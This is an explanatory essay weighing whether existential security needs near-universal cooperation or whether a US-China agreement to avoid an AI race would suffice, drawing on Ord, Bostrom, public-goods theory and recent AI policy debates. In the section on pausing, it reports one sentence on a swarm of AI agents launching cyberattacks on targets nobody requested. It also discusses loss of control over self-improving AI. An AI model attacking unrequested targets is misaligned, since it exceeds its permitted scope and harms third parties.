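# Does existential security need worldwide cooperation, or would a few major powers avoiding an AI arms race be enough?

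## What exactly is in dispute?

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. Some are natural, such as asteroid strikes and supervolcanoes, and others come from human activity, such as nuclear war, engineered pandemics and advanced AI. Writers disagree about how many countries must cooperate to reduce these risks. Many hold that nearly all of them must. Others point out that only a few states can build the most dangerous AI, and think that an agreement among those few not to race each other might achieve most of the reduction in risk.

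### Risk, security and races

*Existential security* (Hobson and Corry, 2023) quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition, under which a catastrophe is existential if it causes either the premature extinction of intelligent life that began on Earth or the "permanent and drastic destruction" of its potential. People could therefore survive an existential catastrophe, such as a collapse from which civilisation never recovers or a dictatorship that nobody could ever overthrow.

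Existential security is the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord's term, from his book *The Precipice* (2020), for a state in which total existential risk is low and stays low. (The political scientist Nathan Sears used the term differently, for a security policy that puts human survival first.) Keeping it low is the demanding part. *What is existential security?*, an Effective Altruism Forum post that collects Ord's passages on the subject, gives his arithmetic. If the risk were 1% per century forever, humanity would last another 100 centuries on average, about 5% of the time it has already survived. If the risk instead started at 1% and fell by a tenth each century, it would never reach zero, but the total over all future centuries (1% + 0.9% + 0.81% and so on) would be only 10%, and the chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe would be slightly above 90%. The post adds that a steady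 decline isn't strictly required. A constant risk of 1 in 100 trillion per year would also total about 1% over a trillion years.

Ord thinks the present is nowhere near this. In an interview with Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020), in *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, he put the risk for this century at about one in six. AI accounts for one in ten: he saw a 50% chance that people build something more intelligent than humanity within the century, and a 20% chance, if they do, that humanity loses control of its future. Engineered pandemics account for one in thirty. These are one philosopher's judgements and nobody can check them against a record. But they bring out a difference in scope that is easy to miss. Take AI's one in ten away from the total and about one in fifteen remains, several times the 1% per century that Ord regards as merely an excellent start. A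 perfect agreement on AI could therefore remove the largest single danger on his list and still fall well short of existential security. (It might lower other risks along the way, if it calmed relations between the great powers. Ord attributes more than a percentage point of this century's risk to wars between them.)

An arms race is a competition in which each side speeds up a dangerous capability because it fears that the other will get ahead. This fear separates it from ordinary rivalry, such as two carmakers competing for customers. Realist scholars of international relations trace the fear to the lack of any authority above states. *International Cooperation Against Existential Risks*, an introduction by a doctoral student in the field, explains that each state must therefore ensure its own survival and can never be certain what the others intend. This leads to the "security dilemma",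 in which one country takes a step that it considers defensive, its neighbour sees the step as aggression and responds in kind, and both keep escalating. The essay *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* criticises Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, for leaving this dilemma out when he writes about China.

Two powers can stop racing in different ways. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would halt dangerous AI advances until they can proceed safely. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, proposes that the same two countries call off the race and run a joint laboratory, so that both obtain "transformative AI" (systems that could guarantee military and economic dominance) at the same time. Either plan would end the race, but they leave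 different problems. An outsider that escapes the restrictions of a halt can catch up and then take the lead. With a joint laboratory, outsiders probably stay behind, but the technology still arrives, with any dangers that don't come from the rivalry.

### The case for wide cooperation

Advocates of wide cooperation could adopt a line from Ord (2022), *What kind of institution is needed for existential security?*, a short essay in the United Nations Development Programme's *2021/2022 Human Development Report* (2022): "Existential security is inherently international". He gives two reasons. The risks cross national boundaries, and humanity has to avoid existential catastrophe every time, with no second chance, which he thinks will take coordination between countries.

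Ord then describes the institution he has in mind. It would need to be at the forefront of forecasting and trusted by the public and elites in many countries. To earn that trust, he suggests learning from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which takes input from all nations. The institution would have to coordinate governments even though the burdens of avoiding risk fall on them unevenly, and governments would have to give up some sovereignty to it. He compares the task to writing a constitution for humanity, one that binds later generations but lets them amend it. Ord concedes that governments don't want this now, but he thinks a crisis could change their minds quickly, as the Second World War did before the founding of the United Nations.

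Joan Rohlfing, then president of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological dangers, made a similar case in an online question-and-answer session, *AMA* (Rohlfing, 2021). She named biological risks, nuclear risks, climate change and AI as the most immediate threats, and said that "no one state can mitigate these threats on its own" and that none can isolate itself from the consequences. She concluded that the world needs global cooperation on an unprecedented scale.

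Governments have used milder language than Ord. The Bletchley Declaration, from Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, describes many AI risks as "inherently international in nature" and therefore "best addressed" through international cooperation (quoted in Greminger, 2026, *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe*). That wording leaves room for less effective approaches, whereas Ord claims that there is no other way.

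### How many states, and how much from each

A treaty between the United States and China would be international cooperation, and it would be consistent with Rohlfing's sentence about what one state cannot do. Someone who thinks a two-power deal would be enough can therefore fully agree with Ord's motto. The disagreement is about how many states must take part and how much each must do. It starts later, where Ord writes of a path that everyone can accept and Rohlfing writes of global cooperation.

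The number of states in an arrangement and how much it requires of them vary separately. The IPCC involves nearly every government but doesn't require any of them to cut emissions. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to an AI dialogue, which is due to meet by November according to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The dialogue involves two states and so far requires little of either, whereas a halt to frontier AI research would require an enormous amount of both.

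A country's participation is necessary if the effort fails without it, and a group of countries is sufficient if the effort succeeds with nobody else. In *The Path to AI Arms Control* (2023), Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, and the political scientist Graham Allison wrote that only the United States and China had the talent, research institutes and computing capacity to train the most sophisticated models. If they were right, both countries were necessary to any serious AI agreement. The pair would be sufficient only if nobody else acquired the means for as long as the agreement had to last. Kissinger and Allison didn't claim that, and they called the moment a "narrow window of opportunity". Similarly, Rohlfing's sentence, if true, shows that one state is not sufficient, but it doesn't show that 190 are necessary.

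Four positions mark out the scale between one country and all of them.

One state could be enough if it got so far ahead that it could protect everybody, or stop everybody else. President Trump comes closest to this view. Greminger quotes him as telling reporters in July 2026 that whoever wins the AI race "is probably going to win, period". Trump was talking about dominance, which would bring existential security only if the winner also made its own systems safe and then prevented disasters elsewhere. Anthropic argues for a version with allies, in which democracies must lead in AI and can then shape the rules that govern it.

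The Lawfare article argues that the United States and China could be enough on their own. If both held powerful AI systems, it argues, the present balance of power would survive and the risk of conflict, "existential or otherwise", would fall considerably.

A few states could also agree among themselves and use their control over chips, computing power or trade to keep outsiders from building dangerous systems. Scher and colleagues base their draft on a coalition of roughly this kind. However, members of such a coalition could restrain their rivals and keep developing AI themselves. Amodei's plan is an example. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes it as an alliance of like-minded democracies that use supply chains and export controls to wall themselves off from autocracies.

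The broadest proposals require nearly all states to take part. Ord's constitution for humanity is one example. Another is the Global Compact on Extreme AI Risk that Greminger favours, although it would require far less of its members: shared definitions of extreme risk, minimum safeguards and ways to respond together.

Almost every country ends up holding back under both control by a small group and near-universal agreement, so the two are more similar than they look from the number of signatories. They differ in whether those countries have consented.

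### Two meanings of "a few states suffice"

People who say that a few states would be enough may mean one of two things. In the stand-alone sense, only those states ever need to hold back, and what other countries do makes no important difference. In the founding sense, those states start an agreement and then bring the others into it by persuasion, payment or pressure.

The history of nuclear weapons shows how much the two senses differ. According to Kissinger and Allison, Washington and Moscow each concluded that the spread of the bomb to other states threatened them both, and together they brought about the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. They count 186 countries that have now pledged not to develop nuclear arsenals. On this account, two states were enough to found the regime, but the restraint consists of promises by the other 186. The example therefore supports the founding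 sense but not the stand-alone one.

Kissinger and Allison use "two AI superpowers" in the founding sense too. They want the American and Chinese leaders to talk first, because AI moves too fast for the decades of negotiation that nuclear arms control took. But they add that "in the longer run, a global AI order will be required", with an agency comparable to the International Atomic Energy Agency. They concede to Ord that outsiders matter and that nearly every country must eventually come under the rules. The remaining dispute is over who goes first, who writes the rules and how the rest come to obey them.

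If the founders of an agreement draft everything themselves, other countries may refuse to join, and the agreement could then fail even if every founder keeps to it. Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* argues that a system which advanced economies design and then present to the rest of the world is unlikely to win the cooperation it needs, and notes that many developing countries are among the most exposed to biological and cyber risks from AI. Hobson and Corry have a related worry that existential security itself could become the practice of "a global security elite" working within existing hierarchies.

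The two senses need different evidence, so the two-power position takes up two rows below.

| Position | Who must hold back | What evidence would favour it |
|---|---|---|
| One state | Every state the leader regards as dangerous | Its lead lasts; it can stop rivals without a war; it can make its own systems safe |
| US-China pair, stand-alone sense | The United States and China | Outsiders would need decades to catch up; earlier two-power deals kept a danger down while other states stayed free |
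| US-China pair, founding sense | Those two first, then nearly all | Other countries joined agreements that two powers had begun, and joined in time |
| Small group that controls the rest | Outsiders, and the members too if they want a halt | The members own something that outsiders need and cannot replace; earlier controls on suppliers held for long periods |
| Nearly all states | Nearly all | Outsiders catch up within a year or two; a small state or a private group can cause the catastrophe; single outsiders have undone earlier agreements |

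Several of these rows depend partly on catch-up time, meaning how long an outsider needs to reach the level at which others have stopped. This has to be estimated from data on chips, talent and the spread of methods, not settled by arguments about sovereignty or fairness. The number of countries that need to cooperate may also differ between dangers. One capable country can deflect an asteroid for everybody, but a disease that a single country fails to eradicate can spread back to all the others.

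## How many countries must act against each existential risk?

Protection from an existential risk is what economists call a public good, because no country can be excluded from it and protecting one country doesn't leave less protection for others. Governments tend to supply too little of such goods, since each hopes that others will provide them. How many governments have to contribute depends on how their efforts combine.

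### How efforts combine

Economists used to assume that contributions to a public good add up. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, compared this rule with two others. Let x₁, …, xₙ be the contributions of n countries, and X the amount of the good they all enjoy.

- Sum of efforts: X = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ
- Weakest link: X = the smallest of the contributions
- Best shot: X = the largest of the contributions

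The total cut in greenhouse gases is the sum of each country's cuts, so the large emitters have to take part. Anomaly (2009), in a review of Scott Barrett's book *Why Cooperate?*, points out that Monaco and Montenegro emit too little to make a significant difference. Eradicating polio, by contrast, is a weakest-link problem because every country has to succeed.

Barrett's *Why Cooperate?* (2007) gives a separate chapter to mutual restraint, in which states agree on what they ought not to do. AI Impacts (2016), a project that studies the future of AI, reprints his examples, which include not using nuclear weapons and not testing them. Every country that could do the forbidden thing has to refrain, so the number required could be two or 190. If a single breach would be disastrous, the weakest-link rule applies, but only to those countries. Barrett's fifth type, common standards such as those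 for measuring time, has little bearing on catastrophes.

Weakest-link goods need the most contributors, but Hirshleifer found that they are undersupplied less than goods for which contributions simply add up, while best-shot goods are undersupplied more. A country that shirks on a weakest-link good lowers its own protection too, and it can't rely on its neighbours' efforts instead. With a best-shot good, every capable country has a reason to wait for another to provide it. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, tested the prediction in experiments with people and confirmed it.

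That is some comfort to those who think everybody must cooperate, but only if every country wants the good and can afford its share. A government that hopes to gain an advantage from a dangerous technology doesn't meet those conditions. Barrett's table, as reprinted by AI Impacts, lists enforcement as a challenge for mutual restraint and for most weakest-link goods, but not normally for single best efforts.

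### Asteroids, nuclear war and engineered pandemics

Deflecting an asteroid is a best-shot good and needs only one capable state. Surveys have also made the task smaller. According to Boslough (2016), two decades of searching would have revealed any asteroid of the 10-kilometre "extinction class" on course for the Earth, but smaller ones that could wreck the climate and kill billions were still out there. Deflection works without other countries, though they may want a say in how the deflecting state does it and who pays.

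The number of states that must show restraint to prevent nuclear war depends on the size of the war. Bostrom (2019), in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, puts the combined Soviet and American arsenals at 70,000 warheads at their peak in 1986. To prevent an all-out exchange on that scale, two governments had to hold back. Nine states now have nuclear weapons, and all nine must refrain from using them to prevent nuclear war of any size. Thomson, a former British diplomat, contrasts the years after the Cuban Missile Crisis, when only Washington and Moscow mattered, with the present, when more and more states and private groups do, in the speech *Getting traction on great power risks*. Every state with plutonium must also guard it well, since a terrorist group could steal it from any state that doesn't.

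The Cold War also shows that cooperation can be difficult even between two countries. Both superpowers accepted that the danger was real, and getting rid of most of their weapons would have saved them trillions of dollars. Yet Bostrom observes that several decades of effort produced only limited disarmament. He attributes much of the stability of the period to missile submarines, which an attacker could not expect to find and destroy in a first strike. From the mid-1960s, neither side could hope to win by striking first. If submarines had been easy to track, both governments would have faced a much stronger temptation to attack, even with only two countries involved.

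Nearly every state with laboratories and trained biologists has to act against engineered pandemics, because a pathogen that escapes in one country can spread to all the others. Bostrom argues that if a single malicious use of a biotechnology could kill billions, it would be unacceptable for even one state to lack the means of preventing misuse within its borders. He compares a state that refused to develop those means, perhaps out of respect for its citizens' privacy, to a failed state that shelters pirates.

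Getting countries to sign a treaty isn't enough. Almost every state has ratified the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, but nobody monitors compliance, as Ohl (2021) points out in the Effective Altruism Forum post *International cooperation as a tool to reduce two existential risks*.

The number could also fall. Bostrom suggests that a few closely watched companies might synthesise DNA for everyone, so that laboratories no longer owned the machines. The states where those companies operate would then carry most of the burden. Ohl imagines a device that makes a vaccine within seconds of exposure to any virus. Whoever invented it could protect the whole world, which would make pandemic defence a best-shot good. He was unsure whether anyone would invent one within a decade. Until something like it exists, pandemic defence is closer to a weakest-link good.

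### Is AI safety a weakest-link good?

Ohl puts AI in the same class as pandemics because a single unaligned superintelligence, one whose goals conflict with human values, might improve itself so quickly that it could stop every other project capable of opposing it. The care taken by all the other developers would then make no difference. The world's safety therefore depends on its least careful developer, who is the most likely to harm everyone else.

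Vision of Earth's short post *Cooperate or perish* shows where this argument is weak. It defines weakest-link goods as those that need the active participation of every member, but for AI and biotechnology it calls for the participation of "every major player". For AI, the argument supports only the second, much narrower requirement.

A careless developer endangers the world only if it can build the dangerous system. If nobody in Malta has the computers or engineers to build superintelligence, Malta could repeal all its AI regulations without bringing superintelligence any closer. The smallest contribution that matters is therefore the smallest among the countries where somebody could succeed. If there are two such countries, both must act. AI Impacts similarly suggests a treaty between the countries with "meaningful" capabilities to develop superintelligence. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*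 (2026) likewise argues that coordination must cover the actors and activities relevant to the hazard, but doesn't need identical rules everywhere.

The required number therefore depends on cost and access. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, divide the inputs to AI into algorithms, data and computing power. Anyone can copy, share or steal the first two fairly easily. Computing power needs physical chips, whose supply chain has several chokepoints. While the most dangerous systems need enormous numbers of chips, few countries can build them. The number rises if chips become cheaper, if better algorithms need fewer of them, or if somebody steals a finished model. (How quickly this might happen is a question about catch-up time, which a later section takes up.)

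Ohl's argument also depends on who builds superintelligence first. He concedes in a footnote that it "cuts both ways" because an aligned superintelligence that came first could stop all the unaligned projects. AI safety would then be a best-shot good, since one success would protect everybody, at least if its owners used it for that purpose. The weakest-link rule applies when a careless developer has a real chance of finishing first, or when a safe system cannot stop the dangerous ones that follow. Ohl bases his case on the observation that projects in several countries already appear to be competing.

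AI safety also combines different kinds of goods, as the breakdown in AI Impacts shows. Working out how to make a superintelligence safe is a best-shot good, because one laboratory can solve the problem and publish the answer. But every capable developer then has to apply that answer, even if the safe method is slower or more expensive. A discovery by one American laboratory would not protect anyone from a Chinese laboratory, or another American one, that ignored it.

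### When the technology becomes cheap

Bostrom's paper is about what happens when there are no longer only a few capable actors. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or grey, and humanity has never drawn a black one, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

His main example is a world of "easy nukes", where anybody could set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. A real atomic bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to make. Governments could try to suppress the secret of easy nukes by closing physics departments, but researchers would work out why, and scientists abroad would discover it themselves. Confiscating all the glass and batteries would hardly be easier. A treaty among the great powers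 would be almost useless, because the main threat would come from individuals anywhere in the world.

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, which is roughly the present one, states cannot reliably stop small groups from breaking the law on their territory, and the world cannot reliably solve coordination problems when vital national interests are at stake. People's motives also vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them.

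Bostrom distinguishes several kinds of vulnerability, which require different numbers of states to act. In "safe first strike", powerful actors have strong incentives to use a weapon that only they possess. These actors might be just two superpowers, and it would help a great deal if even a few governments became more peaceable. In "worse global warming", millions of people each do slight damage that adds up to disaster, and enough states must regulate them. "Easy nukes" requires every state to act. Every large country has some people who would use the weapon, and each government would have to find and stop those on its own territory. For this case, Bostrom wants extremely effective policing within states and strong global governance to deal with any state that won't provide it.

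As a technology spreads, the number of countries that must act can grow from a few to nearly all. Bostrom expects that a dangerous invention may at first require rare skills and special equipment, perhaps for several years, before the average person can use it. An agreement among a few states could work during those years and then fail even if every member kept to it. He doubts that the remaining states would join in time once the danger was obvious, because holdouts and domestic opposition can delay a treaty for decades.

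Near-total prevention would also be grim. Bostrom describes a world in which everybody wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, while AI watches for suspicious movements. If the price fell to about $140 per person per year, the system would cost less than 1% of world output. He doesn't say whether such surveillance would be worth it overall, and he leaves open whether the hypothesis is true. The economist Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that the world is moving towards "easy nukes" and stresses the dangers of relying too heavily on governance.

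Bostrom also sets his threshold for devastation below existential catastrophe. The death of 15% of the world's population would qualify, and humanity could recover from that. A weapon that destroys one city at a time might make the world vulnerable in his sense without threatening extinction. The case for near-universal control is strongest for things that spread or multiply after one release, such as a pathogen or an AI system that copies itself.

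### Adding up the actors

The spread of a dangerous capability matters because each additional actor who has it raises the chance of disaster. Suppose, for illustration, that each of n actors independently has a 2% chance of causing a disaster over some period. The chance that none of them causes one is 0.98ⁿ, so the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.98ⁿ.

| Number of actors | Chance of at least one disaster | The same chance after two actors stop completely |
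|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4% | 0% |
| 10 | 18% | 15% |
| 50 | 64% | 62% |

A perfect pact between two actors removes all of the danger in the first row but hardly any in the last. With enough actors, a catastrophe becomes nearly certain even if each one is very unlikely to cause it. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would use a city-destroying weapon whatever the punishment, which would be more than 8,000 people in a world of 8 billion.

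However, the formula treats all actors as equally dangerous, which favours the case for wide cooperation. Suppose ten actors still have an average risk of 2%, but two leaders have 9% each and the other eight only 0.25% each. The total risk is then about 19%, and a pact between the leaders cuts it to 2%. People who think a US-China deal would remove most of the risk from AI are in effect claiming that the risk is concentrated in this way, while those who disagree expect the other eight to catch up.

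Independence is also a questionable assumption. Ten laboratories that train their systems in the same way may all have the same undiscovered flaw. In the extreme case, either all ten fail or none does, and the total risk stays at 2% instead of rising to 18%. The actors can also change each other's chances of failure. If having more competitors makes everyone hurry, each actor's 2% rises with n, and the formula understates the danger of having many actors. (A later section on models of races covers whether this happens.) A frightening accident in one country could make the others more careful, and a safe leader might prevent the rest from ever taking the same risk.

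Finally, the calculation covers a single period, whereas existential security requires the risk to stay low. Limiting the number of actors isn't enough if the remaining ones never become safer. If a pact leaves only two developers, each with a 2% chance of causing a disaster per decade, there are 20 separate chances of disaster over a century, and the probability of at least one is about 33%.

### Four routes to an AI catastrophe

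Ending the race between the major powers would reduce some dangers from AI much more than others. Emery-Xu and colleagues sort AI risks into accidents, misuse and "structural" risks, which arise when a technology changes people's surroundings or incentives. Here it helps to divide them slightly differently, into safety shortcuts taken under race pressure, mistakes by careful developers, misuse by small groups, and seizure of power by those who control the systems. Ord's one-in-ten estimate for AI doesn't separate these risks.

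A race leads developers to take risks they would rather avoid. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* describes institutions that favour stronger safeguards but fear losing ground to others who move faster. If the United States and China stopped racing, developers in each country would no longer have to fear losing ground to the other, and they could no longer argue that caution only hands victory to a foreign rival. A deal among a few powers would do the most good on this route.

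A pact between major powers would not remove commercial pressure. Emery-Xu and colleagues report that Google, after the success of ChatGPT, said it would "recalibrate" the level of risk it would accept in developing language models. Google and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, are both American companies, so a promise from China would not have ended the competition between them. Each government would have to make its own companies comply for as long as the pact lasted, and domestic oversight can be short-lived. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that a 2023 American executive order required the builders of powerful models to share safety details with the government, and that this requirement disappeared after a change of administration.

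Careful developers can make mistakes even when no rival is hurrying them. Bostrom recounts that before the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954, American scientists calculated that their bomb would yield 6 megatons, with a range of 4 to 8. It yielded 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one isotope of lithium would not contribute to the explosion. Better relations with the Soviet Union would not have corrected this error in the physics.

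Ending an AI race would help with dangers that developers already suspect, because they would have more time to study them. Bostrom imagines that the wartime atomic scientists had found a 1% chance that a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere, and had needed ten more years to settle the question. They would have wanted to wait, but fear of a German bomb might have made them go ahead. Without a rival, they could have finished the calculation. Ending the race would do little about a flaw that nobody has thought of, which Bostrom classes as bad luck rather than a failure of coordination.

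A halt would prevent such errors in new systems for as long as its members kept to it, but a joint laboratory would not.

A great-power deal would do least to prevent misuse by small groups. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe how researchers at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small drug company in North Carolina, used AI to search for toxic molecules. Within a few hours they had about 40,000 candidates, including known poisons such as the nerve agent VX and many others that the software predicted would be far more toxic. Discovering new poisons was almost an afterthought for the researchers.

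This is a warning about access and doesn't show that a small group could end civilisation. The result was only a list of predicted molecules, which somebody would still have had to make and spread. Chemical poisons also don't reproduce, so killing billions would take vast quantities. A pathogen would take far less, which is why AI help with biology is the more serious worry. Some groups have had the motive, since Bostrom notes that the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda both sought nuclear and biological weapons.

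If the great powers slowed down, the most capable tools would reach such groups later. The two governments could also work together against malicious users, as Wong (2026), a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, has proposed. But people would still use models they had already downloaded and models that other countries went on developing. Emery-Xu and colleagues stress that ordinary people can carry AI on ordinary devices, whereas only specialists handle nuclear materials. They see an argument for letting users reach advanced models only through a controlled online connection, which would have to become normal practice before the models spread. Once a model has spread, every state where a group could use it has to work to prevent misuse. The same applies to AI-enabled cyberattacks. *The AI Risk Spectrum* says that preventing them requires international norms and enforcement.

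The owners of an AI system could use it to seize power even if it works exactly as they intend. AI Impacts suggests that leaders in control of superintelligence might capture its benefits for their own country, or only for their political allies, and that this could cause an existential catastrophe even if nobody died. Ending the arms race would make each side less afraid that the other is about to seize world power, and so less tempted to do it first. But it would not stop a president, a party or a company from using the technology against the population of their own country.

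### Could a pact entrench its members?

A pact might even make a seizure of power easier. If only two governments may possess the most powerful AI, each can use it against domestic opponents, and no third country can resist either of them. The two governments might also come to value each other's stability above anyone's freedom. *Existential Risk*, a 2017 report from the Future of Humanity Institute, a former research centre at Oxford, lists global totalitarianism among the leading existential risks, alongside nuclear war and engineered pandemics. On that view, entrenchment is one of the dangers that cooperation is supposed to prevent, so an advocate of a pact can't dismiss it as a side effect.

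A pact between two powers would not create a world government. Bostrom worries that global governance creates a single point of failure, because a harmful ideology that captured it might never permit an alternative that showed people a better way. With two rival governments, at least one alternative remains, and each has reason to expose the other's abuses. This protection is weaker than it sounds, because it depends on the two staying rivals, while the pact is meant to make them cooperate.

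The danger to other countries also depends on what the members keep. Under a verified halt, members give up the systems that would increase their power over everyone else, but they keep their existing lead. Under a joint monopoly, they acquire those systems and deny them to others. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that a monopoly would need less intrusive monitoring than a scheme that supervises AI development in all nations, but might reduce national sovereignty. Great powers have so far refused inspections as invasive as those they accept for smaller states, so they may find the monopoly easier to agree on, even though it gives other countries more to fear.

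## Could one country provide existential security alone?

Ord, Rohlfing and many supporters of a US-China deal assume that no single country can make the world safe. This is false for some dangers, since one country could deflect an asteroid. AI is a harder case. A country could refuse to build dangerous AI, build it first and then protect everyone else, or stop its rivals with threats or sabotage. Most writing on these options is about American policy because the United States leads in AI.

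### Stopping alone

A country that stops building dangerous AI removes the risk from its own laboratories but not from anybody else's. Suppose the leader would reach a dangerous level of AI at time T, and the next developer would get there L months later. If the leader pauses for s months and then resumes, the first dangerous system arrives at

T + min(s, L)

If the leading developer is 12 months ahead, a six-month pause delays the danger by six months, but a ten-year pause delays it by only 12 months because the other developer catches up in the meantime.

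The same limit applies to the plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). In the essay, published in September, Amodei asks AI companies to slow, but not halt, improvements to their models so that safety work can keep up. He was newly worried because AI systems were speeding up the development of their own successors, and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks on targets that nobody had asked them to attack. But he would let democracies slow down only as far as their lead over authoritarian states allows. If they slow by more than that, he warns, Chinese projects "will pull ahead" (quoted in Shultz, 2026, *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*).

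How useful the delay is depends on what researchers can do with it. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because models were then too weak to deceive anybody or act coherently. He writes that studying them to learn about the dangers of later systems was like experimenting on bacteria to understand human psychology. Current models do show the dangerous behaviour, and he believes that "an extra year or two" of work on them could greatly reduce the risk.

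In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, disagrees about the time required. He thinks making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown. The American lead is much shorter than that, so he concludes that the United States will probably need an international agreement.

The slowdowns now under discussion are also much shorter than a year or two. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company may use a much more capable model to help build the next one. Lifland's group estimated that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. These are median estimates with wide uncertainty, and they generously assume that the rule starts in January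 2027 and covers every small improvement.

The formula treats L as fixed, which may be too pessimistic. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that Chinese companies save effort by following American ones. They train their models on the answers of American models (distillation), buy training data that has become cheaper, and copy methods that others have already tested. If American companies slowed down, there would be less to copy, and Chinese companies would slow down too. The article estimates that China is about seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind without this help. It concludes that the United States could probably regulate its own companies and keep its lead without a deal.

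That is a good argument for slowing down alone, but a weaker one for stopping. A follower with nobody to copy still makes progress, and would eventually overtake a leader that stood still. Lifland does want the United States to pause AI research alone as soon as possible, but as a first step towards an agreement, and partly to show China that it is serious about negotiating. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would have the United States resume as slowly as it could without losing.

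### Winning first and protecting everyone afterwards

A country could get more time to work on safety by lengthening its lead. In an interview with ChinaTalk in early 2025, Amodei imagined the United States being two years ahead of China and spending six months of that lead on making its systems safe. He wanted to create the lead with export controls on chips, and admitted that the plan might be futile. He also argued that a lead would reduce the pressure to hurry, because two evenly matched countries would race each other.

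The lead is meant to outlast the safety work. In another essay from early 2025, Amodei called export controls vital to keeping democracies at the forefront. ArnoldIT's *A Case for Export Controls in the Wake of Deepseek Kerfuffle* (2025) quotes his two scenarios. If China can get millions of chips, the US and China will both have extremely powerful AI, and China might then pull ahead by devoting more of its talent and industry to military uses. If it can't, the world will be unipolar, "at least temporarily". According to Corr's *Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China* (2025), the democracies would then offer autocracies a share of AI's benefits in return for not attacking them.

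Together, these texts make a serious case that one country could provide existential security alone. Somebody is going to build superintelligence, and whoever does so first may gain a decisive advantage over everyone else. A careful democracy with a long lead can take its time, whereas a close race would force it to hurry. Once it has a safe system, it can use it to defend other countries against careless or malicious developers. In his November essay, Amodei expects well-built AI to be among the best tools for this. No other country would have to agree, and even a government that cared nothing for safety could not undo the result.

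*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) defines racing as acting mainly to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI) before others do, which entails refusing to slow yourself down and trying to slow your competitors. AGI is AI at least as capable as the best humans at every cognitive task. According to the paper, a supporter of racing has to believe that AGI is possible soon, that controlling it would give a decisive advantage over those without it, that a country's security depends on who gets that advantage, and that some rival is racing or about to race. The paper counts Amodei among the advocates of racing, but his 2026 essays fit only half of its definition, since he wants to slow his own industry as well as hold China back.

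### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman (2024) make the best-developed objection in *The Manhattan Trap*. They accept the premises behind racing, that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that governments know this. They argue that a country racing on those premises must still avoid war between great powers, loss of control over the system, and a dangerous concentration of power at home.

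War becomes more likely because superintelligence could undermine nuclear deterrence. China and Russia can deter an American attack as long as some of their missiles would survive it. If the United States were building a system that could find or disable those missiles, both governments would have reason to attack its data centres and chip factories before the system was finished. They might use cyberattacks or conventional weapons, hoping that a limited strike would not provoke nuclear retaliation.

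Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the United States to race without a serious risk of this. Its rivals might not understand what superintelligence means, but then the United States would have no reason to race them. It might keep its progress secret, but a project of that size shows up in energy use, supply chains and the movements of researchers, and even the wartime Manhattan Project leaked to the Soviet Union. Or China might hold off because it expected to win, but then the race would be very close and the United States would have no spare time for safety.

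The longer a country's lead, the more reason a rival has to attack, which is a problem for anyone who wants to build up a long lead and use it to proceed cautiously. Bauschard (2026) agrees that America cannot simply stop while China continues, but writes in *The Race to What?* that an overwhelming American lead could look to Beijing "like a closing window". He cites a 2025 FP Analytics report which warned that China might move against Taiwan, or disrupt the American effort, if it believed that American companies were close to AGI.

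Advocates of racing reply that China would risk nuclear retaliation if it attacked and would share in the benefits of AI if it didn't. But a government with a decisive advantage could break its promise to share those benefits, and by definition nobody could force it to comply. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider preventive war especially plausible when a country cannot credibly commit in advance not to dominate its rivals.

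The risk of losing control also follows partly from the racers' own assumptions. A country could gain a decisive advantage only if AI improved very fast, perhaps because AI systems were improving themselves. Otherwise, other countries could keep up or intervene in time. Katzke and Futerman don't estimate how likely people are to lose control, but they point out that methods of control that work on one system may fail on a far more capable one, and that fast progress leaves little time to develop new ones.

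Supporters of racing reasonably respond that slowing AI can also slow safety research, because researchers need advanced models to study and may eventually need them as research assistants. That is a reason to build more capable models and examine them, but not to rush to the next level before the examination is finished. Only a country with time to spare can wait until then.

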